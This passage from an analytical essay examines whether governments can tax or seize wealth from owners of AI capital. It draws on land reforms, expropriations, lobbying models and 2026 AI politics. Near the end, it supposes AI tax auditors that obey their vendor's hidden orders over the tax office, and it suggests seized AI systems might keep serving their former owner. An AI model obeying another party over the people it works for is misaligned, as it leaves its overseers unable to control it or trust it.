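A required payout could also work if the law set it as a share of profit instead of assets. Congress tried something like this in 1936, when it taxed the profits that companies kept at 7 to 27 percent. Businesses blamed the tax for the recession that followed, and Congress cut it to almost nothing in 1938 and let it expire the next year. The United States still has a 20 percent tax on hoarded profits, but it exempts money that a company needs for its business, including planned expansion, so it spares the companies that reinvest.

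In the earlier example, where other owners reinvest half of their returns, the company would have to pay out half of its returns to keep its share of wealth steady. The money would also have to leave the founder's control. A dividend to the foundation that owns the company would not help if the foundation could use it to start another company.

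## Land reform and other seizures from dominant owners

Antitrust rulings, payout rules and limits on trusts left most owners with most of their wealth, but governments have also taken property outright, most often land. Land was long the main form of wealth, and in many countries a few families owned most of it well into the twentieth century. Landlords are therefore the closest historical match for owners who hold most of a country's capital.

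The political scientist Michael Albertus distinguishes three kinds of land reform. In redistribution, the only kind that makes landlords poorer, the state takes private land for less than its market value and gives it to people who have little. In negotiation, it pays the market price or more. In colonization, it hands out land it already owns. Kay (2019), in *Land Reform in Latin America*, a review of recent books, objects that colonization is mostly a way to avoid breaking up the big estates.

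### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Before the Second World War, tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's cultivated land. The Japanese parliament passed a mild land reform in December 1945 and, after the American-led occupation demanded more, a stronger one in October 1946. The government then bought all the land that absentee landlords let to tenants, and whatever resident landlords let out above about one hectare (more in Hokkaido). It bought 1.74 million hectares in total, according to Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, and resold the land to the tenants. By 1950, tenants farmed only about a tenth of Japan's farmland.

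Inflation made the purchases almost free. In the autumn of 1945, officials set a formula for land prices based on the price of rice at the time, and they kept it until the reform ended. Rice that cost 150 yen in 1945 cost more than 6,200 yen in 1950. Ouchi calculates in *The Japanese Land Reform* that by then the official price of an average paddy field equaled about 5 percent of one year's crop. Ouchi's figures imply that it had equaled about two years' crop at the start. Landlords sued, arguing that the reform violated their property rights, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1956. Their loss lasted, and by 1965 more than 80 percent of farmers owned all their land, compared with about 30 percent before the war.

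According to Kay, the political scientist Ethan Kapstein argues that the reform had roots in 1920s Japan and that Japan's own government drove it. Even so, landlords faced a government that answered to a foreign army. The first version of the reform was mild, which suggests that parliament would have passed only a mild reform on its own.

In Korea, more than 70 percent of farm households were tenants in 1942. South Korea's land reform act of 1950 required the government to buy the land of absentee landlords and anything above three hectares per farm household. The price was one and a half times the yearly crop, in bills payable over five years. War broke out that June. Late payments and high inflation wiped out much of the bills' value, according to K-Developedia, a Korean development archive. Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* reports that the government distributed about 577,000 hectares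 to more than 1.6 million farmers, some 70 percent of its goal. Many landlords had already sold to their tenants because they expected worse terms from the state.

The South Korean assembly that passed the law was elected in 1948, so the reform was partly democratic. Conservative members delayed and weakened it. But North Korea had given land to its farmers in 1946, and refusing to act would have made the North more attractive to farmers in the South.

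Taiwan had no such assembly. The Nationalist Party took over the island from Japan in 1945, killed thousands of people while crushing an uprising in 1947, and imposed martial law. The party's leaders concluded that they had lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949 because the peasants had deserted them. They were not landlords in Taiwan, so they had little to lose from land reform there.

The party capped rents at 37.5 percent of the crop, then sold public land. From 1953 it took private holdings above roughly three hectares of average paddy or six of dry land. Kim and Wang (2024) report in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* that about 139,000 hectares taken from private owners went to 194,823 families. American aid paid for much of the program. Landlords received 70 percent of the price in ten-year land bonds and 30 percent in shares of state companies, according to Taiwan Today. Kim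 and Wang judge that the government undervalued both, and local elites soon bought up the shares. An owner who wanted to reinvest for growth might have welcomed the shares, since industry was about to grow much faster than farming.

Economists disagree about how these reforms affected harvests. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, found that rice yields grew about 5 percentage points more in Korean counties where tenancy had been 10 points higher. They argue that farmers work harder when they keep the whole crop. In Taiwan, Kim and Wang found that the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of the growth in rice yields, and that breaking up private estates had no effect on yields. *The Fable of Land Reform* reports that Japanese productivity rose least where the most land changed hands. The disagreement matters to voters who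 fear that taking property will make everyone poorer.

### Mexico, Ireland and the Philippines

Mexico's revolution of 1910 to 1917 produced a constitution that allowed the state to break up large estates, and President Lázaro Cárdenas did so on a large scale between 1934 and 1940. By the time the program ended in 1992, about half of the country's arable land had gone to ejidos, village communities whose members could farm the land but not sell or rent it. The landlords did lose this land, but the villagers gained less than one would expect from the acreage. Kay notes that commercial farms kept far better access to water. The party that ruled Mexico from 1929 to 2000 also used its control over the ejidos to secure the villagers' votes.

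Most of Ireland's tenant farmers bought their farms from landlords who agreed to sell. Around 1870, only about 3 percent of Irish farmers owned their land. Tenants began a campaign of rent strikes, boycotts and some violence in 1879, and in 1881 Parliament let courts cut rents, which made being a landlord less attractive. Parliament then lent tenants the money to buy. Under an act of 1903, they could borrow the whole price and repay it over 68 and a half years, usually for less per year than their old rent. The Treasury also paid landlords a 12 percent bonus. By 1914 most Irish farmers owned their farms or were buying them, and in 1923 the new Irish state made the remaining sales compulsory. The landlords lost their estates and their local power but were paid for their land.

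In the Philippines, landlords weakened a land reform while the legislature was writing it. President Corazon Aquino, who came to power after a peaceful uprising in 1986, could make laws by decree until a new Congress met in July 1987. She left the main decisions to that Congress, where landowning families were strong. Its 1988 law let owners keep five hectares and pass on three more to each child who would farm or manage them. It also let companies give farmworkers shares instead of land. Aquino's own family used this option on its sugar estate, Hacienda Luisita, and the Supreme Court did not issue a final order to distribute the land to the workers until 2012. Officials count more than 4 million hectares distributed nationwide since 1988, though much of that was public land.

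When apartheid ended in 1994, 60,000 white farmers held 86 percent of South Africa's farmland. The government promised to redistribute land and offered to buy it at market prices from owners who wanted to sell. By 2007, about 4.2 million of the roughly 25 million hectares promised had passed to Black farmers, according to an article by Albertus for the political science site Good Authority. In January 2025, South Africa adopted a law that allows expropriation without payment in some cases. Within weeks, President Trump cut off American aid, partly in protest.

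### Albertus's count

These cases suggest that elected legislatures are poor at taking land. Albertus tested this in *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, an early version of the research, by measuring how much private land each of 19 countries expropriated each year from 1951 to 1990 as a share of its cultivable land. Together, the countries expropriated about 140 million hectares, an area the size of Spain, France and Germany combined.

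Democracies expropriated an average of 0.9 percent of cultivable land a year and autocracies 1.9 percent. Albertus classified expropriation as extreme if the government took at least 3 percent in a year. With other conditions at typical levels, a democracy had a 6 percent chance of starting expropriation on that scale within five years, compared with 24 percent for an autocracy. Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru each took significantly more land in their autocratic periods than in their democratic ones, and no country showed the reverse, so differences between countries don't explain the gap. The data measure only area, so a hectare of poor pasture counts as much as a hectare in an irrigated valley.

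Guatemala and Chile carried out the two largest democratic land reforms, and military coups reversed much of both. Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, began taking unused land from large estates in 1952. His government offered the American company United Fruit about $600,000 for one large tract, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The U.S. government demanded nearly $16 million. In 1954, a coup organized by the CIA removed Árbenz.

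Albertus extended the count to the rest of the world in *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* (2015), a chapter of his book *Autocracy and Redistribution*. It lists 54 episodes of redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. More than 80 percent occurred where the rulers had split from the landed elite and few institutions could block them, and most of the others were minor. Albertus acknowledges that a list of reforms alone can mislead, so he also tested the two conditions statistically on a worldwide dataset and found support for both.

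In another chapter, *A Theory of Land Reform* (2015), Albertus explains why rulers attack landlords. A ruler who doesn't depend on landlords may see them as dangerous rivals. Destroying them also reassures the ruler's own supporters, and giving their land to the poor makes a rural uprising less likely. Even when a ruler has these motives, reform can fail if the legislature withholds money, landlords control the officials who should carry it out, or judges declare it unconstitutional.

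Peru illustrates both conditions. In the 1960s an elected president proposed a land reform, but opponents in Congress added many exemptions. General Juan Velasco seized power in 1968, closed Congress, and began expropriating the large sugar estates within a year. The land went mainly to cooperatives and state-run farms. Kay recounts that Indigenous communities left out of the distribution invaded some of this land, and that the resulting conflicts helped the Shining Path guerrillas emerge.

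### Why democracies prefer income to assets

Davies, Mehlum and colleagues (2022), in *On the Political Economy of Land Reform*, propose a reason why democracies mostly redistribute income through annual taxes, while dictators occasionally redistribute assets. In their model, a democratic majority taxes away all income from land and shares it equally, so everyone gets the income of an average holding. A dictator who wants to prevent democracy can redistribute land to change who would gain from democracy.

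Suppose democracy would give everyone the income of an average holding, which is 3 hectares. A peasant with 1 hectare would gain the income of 2 hectares. If the dictator gives that peasant another hectare, the gain from democracy falls to 1, and the peasant has less reason to rebel. A landlord with 10 hectares would lose the income of 7. If the dictator adds 5 hectares, the landlord would lose the income of 12 and has more reason to defend the regime. Davies and colleagues find that the dictator's best strategy may be to give land to the elite, which leaves ownership more unequal than before. They are thinking particularly of Zimbabwe, where members of a new Black elite took over some of the large farms that white owners had lost.

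*The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) challenges Albertus most directly. It recorded 372 major reforms in 165 countries from 1900 to 2010 and found that a transition to democracy makes reforms that favor the poor more likely. The findings differ partly because this study counts laws instead of hectares, so a small reform counts as much as a huge one. But the results were similar for reforms that governments carried out, so laws that were never implemented can't fully explain the disagreement. Timing may matter too. Albertus's 2011 dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, found that democracies do redistribute when the old elite is weak at the moment of transition. A new democracy may have a few years in which it can redistribute land before the owners recover their influence.

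Kapstein didn't find strong evidence that autocracies are more likely than democracies to carry out land reform, and faults Albertus for neglecting the role of foreign powers. The United States backed land reform in East Asia to stop communism and gave the same reason for helping to overturn it in Guatemala. Kay asks whether Albertus gives enough weight to the autocrats who prevented or reversed reforms. This is a fair caution against seeing dictatorship as the remedy, because Albertus's own data show that autocracies vary more than democracies on land reform. An autocrat may do more than a democracy either to expropriate landlords or to protect them.

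In *Land Power* (2025), Albertus turned to what happens to the land afterward. The book covers two centuries of upheaval in landholding that he calls the Great Reshuffle, a term he discusses in an interview with Saleh (2025). In many countries the land went to white settlers at the expense of Indigenous people. Elsewhere governments forced farmers into collectives, and Albertus blames collective and cooperative reforms for driving hundreds of millions of people into hunger and poverty. Even peasants who received their own plots often lacked full rights to them. In *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps*, Albertus (2020) found that authoritarian governments in Latin America tended to distribute land this way, which keeps farmers dependent on the state.

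Obeng-Odoom (2026) criticizes *Land Power* for being too enthusiastic about land titles and for neglecting who collects the rising value of land. The second criticism applies to any one-time seizure, because ownership can start to concentrate again as soon as the seizure is over.

### Monks, slaveholders and industrial families

By some estimates, English monasteries owned as much as a quarter of the country's cultivated land, accumulated over centuries. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed more than 800 religious houses and took their property. Parliament passed the necessary acts, and most monks received pensions. When tens of thousands of people in the north rose in protest, the king tricked them into going home and hanged their leaders. Henry needed money for war, so the crown soon sold much of the land to nobles and gentry. When his daughter Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s,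 the buyers refused to give the land back, and the pope's representative let them keep it. Most of the population gained nothing from the seizure, but it lasted because thousands of influential people now owned the land.

The abolition act of 1833 granted British slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending. The roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved got no money and had to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Many recipients invested the compensation in railways, banks and other businesses, so the owners lost their legal power over people but kept much of their wealth. British taxpayers finished repaying the associated debt in 2015.

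In the United States, slaveholders claimed about four million people as property, with a market value of around $3 billion, more than all the country's railroads and factories were worth. Southern states tried to leave the Union after Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860. In 1862 Lincoln offered to pay slaveholders in the border states that had stayed if their states abolished slavery, but the states' representatives refused. The Union army ended slavery in a war that killed about 700,000 people on both sides, and in 1868 a constitutional amendment forbade compensating slaveholders.

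The planters kept most of their land, however, because President Andrew Johnson returned plantations that the army had begun to divide among freed people. The economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found that by 1900 the sons of slaveholders had almost caught up with the sons of families that had been equally rich but held less of their wealth in slaves. They point to family connections and marriage as likely reasons.

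The occupation of Japan took industrial wealth as well as land. The zaibatsu were groups of companies that rich families controlled through holding companies, and the four largest held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies. From 1946 the occupation dissolved the holding companies, sold their shares to the public and barred family members from management. The families received government bonds that they couldn't sell for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of their value. A capital levy of up to 90 percent took much of what the families had left.

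Shares and bank deposits are easier to hide or move than rice fields, but the families had nowhere to send them. Japan's Ministry of Finance describes a decree of February 1946 that froze bank deposits, forced people to exchange their old banknotes and ordered checks of their assets. The families never regained control, but the companies did regroup. By 1948 the United States put Japan's recovery ahead of breaking up its businesses, and the occupation split only 11 of the 325 companies it had marked for possible breakup. Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo companies then bought shares in each other and worked together again. Removing the families was enough for people who objected to their power, but it would not be enough against a company with no human owner and instructions to grow forever.

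### The oil companies

In 1970 a small number of American and European companies controlled most oil production outside North America and the communist countries. By 1980 the governments of the main exporting countries had taken over most of it. They could do this without fighting the owners, who were foreign, had no troops of their own and couldn't move the oil fields. Most governments paid compensation, often based on the value of the equipment in the companies' accounts, which left out the oil in the ground. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages, and Venezuela's elected Congress voted to nationalize the industry from 1976 for about $1 billion in compensation.

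Iran had tried this a generation earlier, when its parliament nationalized the British-owned oil industry in 1951. The British technicians then left, tankers stayed away, and the refinery at Abadan almost stopped. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence organized a coup against the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and Western companies returned. By the 1970s oil-exporting countries had trained more of their own engineers, oil was scarce, and Western governments were less willing to intervene.

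The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi argues that weak rulers are the most likely to nationalize oil, once they learn that their contracts with the companies are unfair. Earlier scholars expected strong rulers to do so because they could better survive the risks, according to a Texas National Security Review book roundtable. In both accounts, the ruler's hold on power matters at least as much as the public's share of the money. A reviewer in War on the Rocks wonders how far Mahdavi's argument extends beyond oil, perhaps to other very capital-intensive foreign investments, a category that would include foreign-owned data centers.

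The table sets these cases beside three in which owners recovered their property or kept most of it.

| Owners | Could the asset leave? | Who held the force | Compensation | Who gained | Did the loss last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries, 1536–40 | No | The king | Pensions for most monks | The crown, then rich buyers | Yes |
| British slaveholders, 1833 | With difficulty | The British state | £20 million | Freed people, though without money or land | Slavery ended, but much wealth survived |
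| American slaveholders, 1861–65 | Partly | The Union army | Almost none | Freed people, though mostly without land | Slavery ended, but families largely recovered |
| Irish landlords, 1885–1923 | No | The British, then the Irish state | Market price, often with a bonus | Most farmers | Estates gone, money kept |
| Mexican landlords, 1917–92 | No | Revolutionary armies, then a ruling party | Little | Villagers and the party | Mostly |
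| Japanese landlords, 1946–50 | No | A foreign army | Almost none after inflation | Most tenants | Yes |
| Zaibatsu families, 1946–50 | Only if borders were open | A foreign army | Bonds that inflation eroded | Small shareholders, then other companies | For the families, not for the groups |
| South Korean landlords, 1950 | No | A new state with American backing | Bills that inflation eroded | Most tenants | Yes |
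| Taiwanese landlords, 1953 | No | A one-party state | Bonds and shares | Tenants and the party | Yes |
| Guatemalan landlords, 1952–54 | No | An army that abandoned the president | Bonds at the declared tax value | Peasants, for two years | No |
| Foreign oil companies in Iran, 1951–53 | Oil no, technicians yes | Iran, until a foreign-backed coup | Offered but never agreed | The Iranian state, briefly | No |
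| Philippine landlords, from 1988 | No | An elected government close to the landlords | Yes, often after lawsuits | Some farmworkers | Partly |
| Foreign oil companies, 1970s | Oil no, skills yes | The exporting states | Often the book value of equipment | Rulers and public budgets | Mostly |

### Does it take a war?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only violent shocks have ever greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilization warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. In Japan, one of his best examples, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945, before the occupation had redistributed any land. Bombing, inflation and wartime controls on rents and dividends had ruined many of the rich. Scheidel treats the Korean and Taiwanese land reforms as products of war and the fear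 of communist revolution.

The peaceful cases mostly fit the thesis. Britain ended slavery and Irish landlordism by paying the owners, so those measures shifted power much more than they reduced fortunes. Violence preceded both, with a large slave rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and the campaign against Irish rents. Venezuela took its oil industry peacefully, but from foreigners who couldn't vote there. Sweden's wage-earner funds, which the labor movement designed to buy up companies gradually, never came close to controlling them.

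The Indian state of Kerala is the hardest case for Scheidel's argument. Its voters elected a communist government in 1957, which immediately began land reform. The national government dismissed the state government two years later after mass protests, but later elected governments resumed the reform, and a law that took effect in 1970 gave more than a million tenants the right to own the land they farmed. Landlords received far less than the market value. India's parliament had amended the constitution to protect land laws from legal challenge, which removed one of the obstacles Albertus describes. Elsewhere in India, legislatures full of landowners left generous loopholes in their limits on farm size, and states redistributed less than 2 percent of the country's farmland under these laws.

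Kerala shows that voters can take property from domestic owners without a war or a dictator. But many of its landlords were small, and none controlled the national economy. Scheidel's thesis is also hard to test, because wars have been so common that almost any large reform follows one within a generation. He can also count the fear of violence as well as violence itself. As a claim about what has usually happened, his thesis agrees with Scheve and Stasavage's finding that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich when the vote alone didn't.

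Most owners who permanently lost their property held something they couldn't move and had no army to defend it. Whoever took it often came from outside the country or ruled without elections. American slaveholders were an exception because they raised an army, though they lost, and the zaibatsu families were an exception because their property could be moved. South Korea, Kerala and Venezuela are at least partial exceptions because elected governments took the property there.

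A list of famous seizures makes success look more common than it was, because reforms that no legislature ever debated leave little trace. Albertus's Latin American data help correct for this because they include the years without reform. If a democracy has an independent 6 percent chance of starting an extreme reform in each five-year period, its chance of starting at least one is about 12 percent over ten years and 54 percent over 63 years. In the earlier example, reinvestors come to own half of all wealth in ten years at a 100 percent return and in 63 years at a 10 percent return. Even a reform that Albertus counts as extreme might take only 3 percent of the land.

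### Could a government seize data centers?

Like an oil field, a data center is large and easy to find, and the police can enter it. Its owner can't move the building or its power lines. The owners of today's AI companies have no armies. Many countries also host foreign-owned data centers, and foreigners have been the easiest owners to expropriate.

The contents of an AI data center are less like land. Chips account for most of its cost, and an owner who expects a seizure can load them onto trucks. If they lose 30 percent of their value a year, the rate Trammell cites, they would be worth about half as much after two years in court, whereas the fields of Hacienda Luisita were still valuable after 24 years. The owner can also copy the AI models to another country in hours. A government would do better to seize the shares of a company registered in its territory, but it would still need to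 control the copies abroad.

Obedient AI may also be harder to take over than a rice field, which feeds whoever farms it. Officials who seized a data center without the passwords and encryption keys might be unable to use the machines, or the machines might keep following the owner's orders. If officials did get control, they would be in a stronger position than Iran was in 1951, because AI systems doing technicians' work wouldn't go home with the former owner.

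The balance of force could also change. Irish and Japanese landlords faced states that had far more soldiers than the landlords could hire. Reinvestors who owned most robots and robot factories could build as many guards as they wanted, or supply the machines that the state's army depended on. No foreign power could force the United States to seize owners' property, as the United States forced Japan to do. American support might also protect AI companies in smaller countries, as it protected United Fruit.

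Seizure would also require rulers who had split from the owners. Taiwan's Nationalists could take land from the island's landlords because the party neither owned that land nor depended on its owners. A government that ran its ministries and army on the reinvestors' machines would risk much more by seizing them.

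## How owners influence government without leaving

Owners can influence a government without lobbying it. Officials need private investment for jobs and tax revenue, so they avoid laws that might discourage it. Political scientists call this influence structural power because it comes from the owners' place in the economy. Owners can also influence government deliberately, by funding campaigns, hiring lobbyists or offering officials jobs after they leave office.

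### Governments that fear a slump

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in every market economy. A government can forbid a company to build a factory but can't order it to build one. If a new law lowers expected profits, some companies cancel projects, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. No company has to intend this or even mention it to a minister. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison because reforms that threaten profits are punished automatically.

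*Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of the German state of Brandenburg, whose social democratic government dealt with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory. In February 2024, nearly two-thirds of voters in the local town opposed expanding the factory. The vote wasn't binding, and in May the town council approved a smaller expansion.

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, and cut them more during economic crises. Lindblom's theory predicts this pattern, but a government might also cut taxes in a slump because its economists recommend it.

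### What a government can tax without losing investment

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the theory with a formal model and concluded that it is false once the right taxes are in place. Those taxes apply only to the profits that owners take out and spend, and exempt whatever they reinvest.

Suppose the tax rate on withdrawn profit is t and never changes. An owner who reinvests a dollar gives up 1 − t dollars of spending today. Next year the dollar has become 1 + r, and the owner can withdraw it and spend (1 − t)(1 + r). The reward for each dollar of spending given up is

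(1 − t)(1 + r)/(1 − t) = 1 + r,

which is the same as without a tax. In effect the government pays a share t of every investment and later collects the same share of the proceeds. It can set a high rate, hand the revenue to workers, and still leave owners as willing to invest as before.

The result changes if owners expect the rate to rise. If it is t₀ now and will be t₁ next year, the reward becomes

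(1 + r)(1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀).

If there is no tax today, a 50 percent tax next year and a 5 percent return, an owner who invests $100 instead of spending it gets back $52.50. Most people would rather spend the $100. Investment therefore falls while reformers are still campaigning for the tax, which works against them, and recovers once the tax is law.

Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that the argument holds even when capital can move freely between countries, if owners expect stable taxes. In their model, an owner who keeps building machines owes no tax, whereas in the earlier model of tax competition, capital left because the tax applied to every machine in the country.

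For a majority that wants to restrain reinvestors, a tax on uninvested profit has the same flaw as a consumption tax. Suppose a reinvestor has $1 billion, earns 5 percent and reinvests 98 percent of the profit. An 80 percent tax on the uninvested profit takes $800,000, and the fortune still grows by 4.9 percent. A 2.5 percent wealth tax, which could hold shares steady at this return, would take $25 million.

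The majority therefore needs to tax reinvested profit or wealth, and officials may fear that such a tax will cause the slump Lindblom described. But reinvestors have little to gain by stopping, because unlike ordinary owners they have no better use for the money than investing it. With a 5 percent return and a 2.5 percent wealth tax, a reinvestor who keeps investing still grows richer. If there is nowhere untaxed to invest, stopping for good would defeat the owner's purpose.

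A temporary strike is more plausible. After paying the wealth tax, the reinvestor with $1 billion has $25 million of profit left. Leaving that money idle for a year costs about $1.25 million, while repealing the tax would save the reinvestor $25 million a year. But each owner would prefer that the others strike, and would be strongly tempted to keep building.

Full automation would also make a slump less frightening, because nobody would lose a job. In the earlier example with a 100 percent return, the tax that holds shares steady slows the economy's growth from 75 percent a year to 50 percent, which voters might not notice. Officials would still have reason to worry if a few owners supplied nearly all of the revenue that people lived on.

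### Buying back what the vote gives

Owners who can't rely on an automatic slump to influence government can spend money on politics. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish de jure power, which the law gives people through rights such as the vote, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organization. When a reform gives citizens more de jure power, the elite has a reason to acquire more de facto power.

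In their model, M owners each spend an amount x on influence, and every dollar buys φ units of power. Elections give citizens an advantage η. Citizens also have a source of power that varies from year to year, ω, which depends on how well they happen to organize. The owners get their way when

φMx ≥ η + ω.

Citizens could also spend money on influence, but in the model only owners do, because each owner has far more at stake than each citizen. A $100 billion tax on 200 owners, roughly the size of California's proposal, would cost them an average of $500 million each. Divided among 40 million residents, the revenue would come to $2,500 per person.

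They go on spending until another dollar no longer raises their expected gains by a dollar. Elections don't change that calculation, except that the owners start further behind. They catch up by spending more:

x(democracy) = x(dictatorship) + η/(φM).

If the vote is worth as much to citizens as $1 billion of political spending, each of 200 owners spends an extra $5 million, and the owners win exactly as often as they would without elections. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The result holds only if a dollar buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If a dollar buys less in a democracy, owners win less often there, but still some of the time.

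The American South is their main historical example. Freed people gained the vote after the Civil War, but planters kept a system of cheap plantation labor for generations by disenfranchising, intimidating and lynching Black citizens.

The model is discouraging for citizens facing reinvestors. Owners win more often when there are fewer of them, and compounding concentrates ownership. They also win more often when they are patient, because some of the benefits of influence arrive later, and reinvestors are about as patient as owners can be. A somewhat stronger democracy can leave citizens worse off because it gives owners more reason to fight it. Owners can find it pointless to spend on influence only when the citizens' legal advantage is very large, and democracy then becomes permanent.

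In a second version of the model, abolishing elections is harder than influencing policy. Democracy can then last a long time while serving the elite, which Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Owners may get their preferred policies even more often than under a dictatorship, because in a democracy they spend to restore the dictatorship as well as to influence current policy.

Acemoglu and Robinson recommend combining democratic reform with measures that make political money less effective or reduce what the elite can gain from it. Campaign finance laws might make the money less effective. Reducing the gain is awkward here because the reinvestors would gain freedom from the tax, so reducing that gain means lowering the tax. A lower tax would provoke less lobbying but might not stop the reinvestors' share from rising. Acting early helps because owners owe less tax while their fortunes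 are small, and so have less reason to fight it.

### Does policy follow the rich?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of who gets their way in American politics. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income scale, and with those of major interest groups.

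The middle group's support had almost no effect on policy once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups, though it seemed to predict policy when considered alone. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, compared with 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported.

Critics point out that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In 2015 Omar Bashir found in simulations that the method tends to underestimate the middle's influence by a wide margin. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle on 47 percent.

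That is far from rule by the rich, but it also means that the middle lost slightly more than half the time despite being the larger group. A larger problem for the present question is that the affluent in this study had household incomes of about $146,000, a group that includes many professionals but few billionaires. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 much wealthier people around Chicago for a 2013 study. Only 17 percent wanted the government to redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with about half of the general public. Owners and voters may therefore agree on most policies but still disagree on redistribution, the policy that matters here.

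### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

AI companies lost two conspicuous contests in 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline that day, within a week of releasing them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

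Anthropic complied but objected that the order didn't specify any security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The department never explained them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

The episode shows that a government can still stop a leading AI company from selling its best product without waiting for Congress. It is weaker evidence of what majorities can do, because voters had no part in the decision. The order also restricted a product, while the company's owners kept all their shares. Owners have more to gain from friendships with officials when those officials can close a business without giving reasons.

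### The midterm elections

The industry's other defeat came from voters. AI companies' executives and investors paid for two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. The other network, Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

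The networks spent more than $20 million on one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." The same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

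The networks had grown cautious by then. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, lost far more. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but Brown won. Its main network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

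These results are good evidence that it is hard to overcome voters' strong opinions with money, but weaker evidence that owners lack influence. White explains that the crypto groups spread money across safe seats to reward loyal politicians, and that much of the groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of being targeted next. Brown's victory should reduce that fear, but the politicians in safe seats are still indebted to the groups for their support.

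The sums were also small compared with what owners would owe under a serious tax. A single owner worth $10 billion would owe $250 million a year under a 2.5 percent wealth tax, about three times what the AI groups spent on the whole election. Nobody was proposing such a tax in these races. The reinvestors could keep compounding their wealth even if Congress adopted every safeguard that Public First wants.

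### Writing the rules and running the machines

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies do best on technical questions that few voters follow. AI regulation raises many such questions, and AI companies employ most of the people who understand them. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of their AI law.

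Anthropic objected to the June order but said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to ABC News. Ten days before the order, President Trump had created a voluntary framework for testing advanced models for up to a month before release.

Legislators need engineers' advice to write such rules, and some companies have asked for rules that would restrict them. But an industry that helps set the agenda is unlikely to raise the subject of its owners' wealth.

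Government also depends on these companies as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following February, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The government could therefore drop a supplier that defied it, but the Pentagon needed time to do so even with at least three others available.

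A government can replace a supplier that refuses to help when other suppliers disagree with the refusal. If one company won't provide surveillance software, for example, the government can try another. But if reinvestors own all the companies, it may find none eager to help tax large AI fortunes.

### When the tax auditor belongs to the taxpayer

Suppose the tax office replaces its auditors with AI systems rented from a reinvestor's company. The tax office gives the systems their daily instructions, but the company trains and updates them and can override those instructions. If the company tells the systems to be lenient, they will obey it over the tax office, without any malfunction.

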